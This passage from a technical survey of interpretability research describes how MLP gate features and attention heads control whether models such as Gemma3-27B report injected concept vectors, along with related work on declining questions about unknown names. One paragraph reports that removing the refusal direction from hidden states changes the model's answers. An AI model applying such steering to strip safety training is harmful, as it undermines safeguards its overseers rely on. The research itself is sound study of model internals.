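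The measures in the table below are not interchangeable. Changes in the lens output have their own rows because they combine what a component writes with the effect of rescaling.

| Task | Model | Measure | Attention's role | MLPs' role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | GPT-2 small | Direct effect, including routes through later MLPs | Three heads copy the name and two oppose it | Not measured separately |
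| Choosing the right name | GPT-2 small | Removal | Backup heads take over when the name movers are gone | Any one after the first is dispensable, but not all of them |
| Choosing the right name | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B | Removal | One head in the first layer is essential | Not tested |
| Recalling a capital | GPT-2 small | Direct projection of head outputs | Two heads bring the country to the last position | Not measured here |
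| Recalling a fact | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B | Removal | Losing first-layer attention cuts accuracy by more than 90% | Not tested |
| Finding a later year | GPT-2 small | Direct effect | Heads supply the start year and contribute less to the answer | Layers 8–11 favour later years |
| Avoiding a forbidden word | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Direct contribution, last layer | −0.8 in failures, −1.2 in successes | +12.4 in failures, +9.7 in successes |
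| Avoiding a forbidden word | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Replacement of one layer's output | Probability changes by at most 0.10 | Not tested separately |
| Counting letters | Qwen2.5-3B | Change in lens reading | Last layer widens the gap by 9 points | Last two layers widen it by 4 and 8 points |
| Counting letters | Llama 3.2 3B | Change in lens reading | Almost none | Last layer widens the gap by 7.5 points |
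| Continuing a sentence | Pythia-410M | Removal from layer 12 onwards | Top token falls to sixth, with little change in entropy | Top token falls to second, with a large change in entropy |
| Classifying elliptic curves | Two-layer transformer | Direct contribution | Less than 15% of logit variance | Last MLP dominates |
| Solving Sudoku | Eight-layer transformer | Direct contribution | Middle-layer heads lower illegal digits and raise absent ones | Last-layer neurons raise all nine digits of one cell |
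| Solving Sudoku | Eight-layer transformer | Removal | Illegal placements gain 0.94–1.69 logits | The correct placement loses 11.4 logits |

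## MLP features that hold a default answer in place

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reported in March 2026 that gate features in Gemma3-27B keep the model answering "No" to a question about injected thoughts until earlier features suppress the gates. The researchers selected the gate features by direct attribution and then changed their activity, which also showed where attribution alone would have misled them.

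### The injection experiment

The researchers made a vector for each of 500 concepts, such as garlic, silk and irony. For garlic, they recorded the residual state at layer 37 of 62 at the end of the prompt "Tell me about garlic" and subtracted the average state for 100 unrelated words. In a new conversation, they added four times this vector to the residual stream at layer 37. They told the model that a researcher would inject a "thought" in half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A second language model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as failures to detect.

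Across 100 trials per concept, Gemma reported an injected thought 38.2 percent of the time on average. Without an injection, it never reported one when the question carried a trial number from 1 to 10, but a question labelled "Trial 30" reliably led it to report a thought about apples. The detection rate depended heavily on the concept. It was at least 90 percent for 55 concepts, including garlic and chocolate, and zero for 63, including silk and irony.

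The researchers scored naming separately, after starting the model's reply with "Yes". A vector for bread can directly raise the score of "bread", but it has no obvious connection to "Yes", so some later component has to turn an unusual state into a different answer.

### Attention layers and MLP layers compared

To find that component, the researchers replaced the output of one later layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing an attention layer's output had little effect on detection. Replacing the layer-45 MLP's output lowered detection from 39.0 to 24.2 percent, the largest drop for any layer. That MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when the researchers patched its output from injected runs into runs without an injection. It again had the largest effect when they injected the vectors at layer 29.

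They also examined the 50 attention heads with the largest gradient-based attribution. For each head, they trained probes to distinguish detected concepts from undetected ones, using the residual stream just before and just after the head added its output. On average, the head's output lowered the probes' accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

Attention may still be necessary for detection. When one attention layer loses its normal output, the others can compensate, and a separate attribution analysis found substantial contributions from attention in layers 39 and 61. The replacements do show that a single MLP layer controls a good part of the answer and that no single attention layer does.

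### Selecting the gates

The researchers then decomposed the MLP outputs into transcoder features. They used direct logit attribution, omitting the final norm's divisor, to score how much each feature raised the "Yes" logit relative to the "No" logit. They took the 200 features with the most negative scores, which promote "No" the most, as candidate gates. These features lie in layers 45 to 61.

The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, responds in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". Another, in layer 50, responds before "no" in phrases such as "look no further". These examples don't involve thoughts or injections.

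The top gate was most active when there was no injection. Its activity fell as the researchers increased the strength of the vector in either its original or reversed direction, so a plot of activity against strength looks like an upside-down V. The correlation between the gate's activity and the size of the injection was −0.85.

A single transcoder feature can't easily produce this shape directly from the injected vector. It takes a dot product with the state and applies a threshold, so, norms aside, its activity can either rise or fall as the strength increases from negative to positive, but not both. Two earlier features could produce the shape together if one responded to positive strengths, the other to negative ones, and both suppressed the gate. In an invented example, the gate starts at 10 and loses 2 for each unit of activity in either earlier feature. At injection strength $s$,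 its activity is

$$g(s)=\max\big(0,\;10-2\,[\max(0,s)+\max(0,-s)]\big)=\max\big(0,\;10-2|s|\big)$$

Suppose that "No" leads "Yes" by $g-6$ logits.

| Run | Gate activity | Lead of "No" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 10 | 4 | "No" |
| Strength 3 | 4 | −2 | "Yes" |
| Strength −3 | 4 | −2 | "Yes" |
| Strength 3, gate reset to its no-injection value | 10 | 4 | "No" |
| No injection, gate patched to its strength-3 value | 4 | −2 | "Yes" |
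| Strength 3, gate set to zero | 0 | −6 | "Yes" |

### Turning the gates back on

In a run with an injection, the paper's main intervention resets each gate to the activity it has without one. The paper calls this an ablation, but it turns the gates back up, because the injection has suppressed them. Setting the gates to zero would instead suppress them further and, as in the last row of the example, make "Yes" more likely.

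If $F$ is a feature's current activation, $T$ is the target and $w_f$ is the feature's decoder vector, the researchers add

$$\Delta=(T-F)\,w_f$$

to the MLP's actual output, after the norm that Gemma applies to it. The part of the output that the transcoder fails to reproduce therefore stays in place. For a reset, $T$ comes from a run without an injection. For patching, the researchers take $T$ from a run with an injection and apply the change to a run without one.

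They tested three groups of features this way, on 100 randomly chosen concepts.

| Features changed | Detection after a reset | Detection after patching, with no injection | Naming after a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 gates | Falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | At most 25.1% | Falls from 57.7% to 46.2% |
| 200 features credited most with "Yes" | No meaningful change | Near zero | Not reported |
| About 441,000 evidence carriers | Falls from 38.6% to 13.8% | About 10.5% | Falls from 57.7% to 38.3% |

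Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of the detections, so the model's change of answer depends largely on the gates being suppressed. In the patched runs, where the researchers had added no concept vector, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1 percent of the time, so suppressing the gates is only partly sufficient. The remaining detections must depend on other features, on the MLP output that the transcoders miss, or on attention.

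When the researchers reset the gates, naming fell much less than detection. The model still had most of the information about the concept, but it no longer answered "Yes" unless they started the reply for it. The gates therefore mainly affect how that information is routed to the output.

### The features credited with "Yes"

Changing the features at the other end of the attribution ranking had no meaningful effect on detection, even though their scores alone suggested that they would produce the answer "Yes". Several of them respond to surprised interjections in informal text, and the injection did activate such features.

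This may be partly because both interventions swap values between runs. A feature that promotes "Yes" equally with and without an injection would keep the same value after the swap, so these tests can't detect its contribution, though zeroing it could still change the output.

The choice of target token may also matter. Gemma's successful reports often start with something other than "Yes". The paper's examples for chocolate and garlic begin "Oh... oh wow" and "I detect", while its examples of failed detection all begin with "No". The score for "Yes" therefore covers reports of an injection less completely than the score for "No" covers denials. The researchers didn't test whether other opening words would have identified features with a causal effect.

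### Evidence carriers

Attribution to "Yes" and "No" can also miss the features that suppress the gates. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to the injected vector for granite and helps suppress the top gate, but there is no reason for that feature to promote the word "Yes" directly.

The researchers found these features, which they call evidence carriers, by looking for activity that rose with injection strength and was correlated with detection and naming. They also required each feature's output to point against the gate's input direction:

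$$w_f\cdot e_{\mathrm{gate}}<0$$

Here $e_{\mathrm{gate}}$ is the gate's encoder vector. Direct attribution uses a similar dot product, with a token direction instead of the encoder vector. Comparing features with token directions helped locate the gates, but tracing the computation further back required comparing features with each other.

Hundreds of thousands of features met the criteria. They are most common in layer 38, just after the injection. Some respond to one subject, such as astronomy for the concept "constellations", and others respond to interjections or changes of topic in informal writing. Different concepts therefore suppress the same gates through partly different sets of features.

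For six example concepts at strength 4, resetting the carriers roughly doubled the top gate's activity, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Some increase was expected because the researchers chose carriers for suppressing the gate, but resetting features only weakly connected to the gate left its activity almost unchanged. The increase occurred both for trees, which the model detected 97 percent of the time, and for monuments, which it never detected.

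The gate was less suppressed for poorly detected concepts, which may be why the model kept answering "No". But the correlation between the gate's activity and detection was only −0.23, so this one gate explains little of the difference in detection between concepts such as garlic and silk. A regression on 4,500 features from the layers after the injection predicted 62 percent of the variation in detection rates, compared with 44 percent for a regression on the concept vectors.

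Individual carriers have little effect on the answer. Resetting fewer than 200 gates lowered detection more than resetting all 441,000 carriers did. But resetting the carriers reduced naming more, which makes sense if many of them represent the concept itself.

### Where the default comes from

The default "No" seems to develop after pretraining. The base version of Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought in 42.3 percent of trials without an injection, and about as often in trials with one. The top gate's inverted V was also much weaker in the base model. OLMo-3.1-32B has public checkpoints from each stage of training, and its false reports fell to nearly zero only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

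Training to refuse harmful requests appears to add a separate tendency to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's hidden states, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false reports rose from zero to 7.3 percent. The gates kept their inverted-V activation pattern, so they aren't simply part of the refusal mechanism.

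The researchers also trained a single vector to add to an MLP's output on every prompt. At layer 29, this vector raised detection of injections by 74.7 percentage points on 100 concepts held out of training. The logit lens showed "YES" among the vector's tokens in layers 33 to 36, but adding the vector on every prompt caused no false reports.

With the trained vector in place, the top gate was already suppressed, and attribution shifted to features in layers 58 to 61. The vector didn't improve the model's self-knowledge in general, and it made the model much worse at recognising text that someone else had written into its replies. The researchers think the vector mainly makes the model answer more assertively.

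### Does injection just make "Yes" more likely?

An injected vector might raise the score of "Yes" for any question, whether or not the model has noticed anything. Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, found the same pattern of shifts for detection questions and unrelated control questions in the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured the effect in Llama-3.1-8B with factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Their strongest injection at layer 0 moved the detection question 3.19 logits towards "Yes" and the factual questions 3.22 logits. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

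Gemma's lack of false reports doesn't answer this objection, because the trials without an injection contain no vector that could push the model towards "Yes". The geometry of the concept vectors is better evidence against it. The researchers took the difference between the average vectors for well-detected and poorly detected concepts, then split each concept vector into a part along that difference and a remainder. When they replaced the first part in well-detected concepts with values from the poorly detected group, detection fell from 66.1 to 39.0 percent. Swapping only the remainders lowered it to 44.4 percent, so detection doesn't depend on a single direction.

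The researchers also took pairs of concepts, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected both the difference and its reverse. The model detected both injections for 23.3 percent of pairs of well-detected concepts and 3.2 percent of pairs of poorly detected ones. If an injection worked only by moving the state along one direction that promotes "Yes", reversing it should have promoted "No".

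Both results are evidence against a single "Yes" direction, but an injection might still weaken "No" as an answer to many questions, whichever way the vector points. Gates with an inverted V would have that effect, and the top gates respond to "no" in ordinary text. Resetting the same gates while the model answers factual questions, with and without an injection, would help show whether they control just this report or negative answers in general.

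Tests that don't use "Yes" and "No" avoid the problem. In a second task from Hahami and colleagues, Llama had to say which of ten sentences the vector had been injected into. It was right up to 88 percent of the time for injections in early layers, compared with 10 percent by chance. A general shift towards "Yes" wouldn't help it pick the right sentence, so the same model can have a strong "Yes" bias and still use information about where an injection occurred.

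*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a different objection, that a model's reports of an injection may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. The study added trials that changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced the original result when it had to choose between an injection and no injection. When it could also answer that the text was responsible, it could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

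This is compatible with the proposed circuit. Lindsey (2026) had already suggested in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a detector of abnormal activations might explain the reports, but did not test for one. Evidence carriers that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress a shared set of gates could be such a detector. The gate experiments show how a disturbance changes the answer, but not that the model represents the disturbance as an injection.

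### A default answer controlled by attention heads

The detailed evidence for the gates comes from one model, partly because few other models of that size have public transcoders. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that transcoder features may not match the model's own computation and that the language model judge could be unreliable. They studied attention heads directly in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and scored answers from the logits at the first output position.

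Zou and colleagues gave models a prompt containing ten labelled tokens and added a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They searched the middle layers for a set of 32 attention heads that together had the greatest effect on whether the model gave a label. In runs with the vector, resetting these heads' outputs to their values from runs without it made all three models answer "none" more often. Inserting the heads' outputs from runs with the vector into runs without it made the models give a label more often.

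Zou and colleagues call these gate heads, although they are attention heads, not MLP features. One or two router heads in a later layer help choose which position the model names. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 percent. As in Gemma3-27B, whether the models report an injection and what they report depend on partly separate components.

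Attention may play a greater role because of the task. Zou and colleagues inject the vector at an earlier token, so only attention can carry its effects to the last position. In the Gemma3-27B experiments, the vector is apparently also present where the model answers, so MLPs at that position can respond to it directly. Zou and colleagues didn't study the MLPs, so their results don't show whether the three smaller models have MLP gates.

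### Declining to answer about unknown names

A model that declines to answer a question about an unfamiliar person may also be giving a default answer. According to Kazei's summary of earlier work in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku decline unless features for recognised names suppress that response. This resembles the gate circuit, but the suppression comes from recognising a name rather than from evidence of an injection.

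Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested two of the features that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues reported in 2025. One is more active for known names and the other for unknown names. Steering Gemma 2 2B strongly along the unknown-name feature raised its refusal rate on questions about unknown names from 33 to 79 percent. But setting the feature to a high value within its normal range raised the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to 4.2.

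Che and Li also swapped the features' values between matched questions about known and unknown names. If a feature fully controlled the difference in how often the model declined, copying its value from one question to the other would transfer the whole difference. Copying values from unknown-name questions into known-name ones transferred 12 percent of the difference for the unknown-name feature and 5 percent for the known-name feature. Copying in the other direction removed 7 and 20 percent, respectively. None of these effects was clearly different from zero.

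By the same calculation, patching the gates in Gemma3-27B reproduced up to 64 percent of the difference between runs with and without an injection, and resetting them removed 74 percent. The evidence for a causal role is therefore much stronger for the gates than for either name feature. The comparison somewhat favours the gates, because it compares 200 of them with a single name feature. The gates' suppressed values also come from runs with an artificial vector, so the result doesn't show how much the gates vary or matter in ordinary conversations.

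Qwen3-1.7B has the opposite default. When Kazei gave it 784 factual questions, it attempted most of them and got many wrong. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all began with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei looked for a feature that marked the wrong answers and found none comparable to the features that marked refusals.

One sparse autoencoder feature produces the opening of these refusals. Applying the logit lens to its decoder vector gives variants of "as", including Chinese equivalents. The feature was active on every refusal and on 49 percent of wrong answers. When Kazei added the vector to the last layer's state on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, the most likely first token became a refusal opening every time. The logit lens tokens correctly predicted this feature's direct effect, unlike those for the features credited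 with "Yes" in Gemma.

However, only about a third of the replies with a forced opening went on to refuse. The others answered, for example with "As of 2024" followed by a name. Writing the opening words for the model, without changing any hidden state, gave about the same refusal rate. The feature controls how the reply starts, and scoring only the first token would have greatly overstated its effect on refusal.
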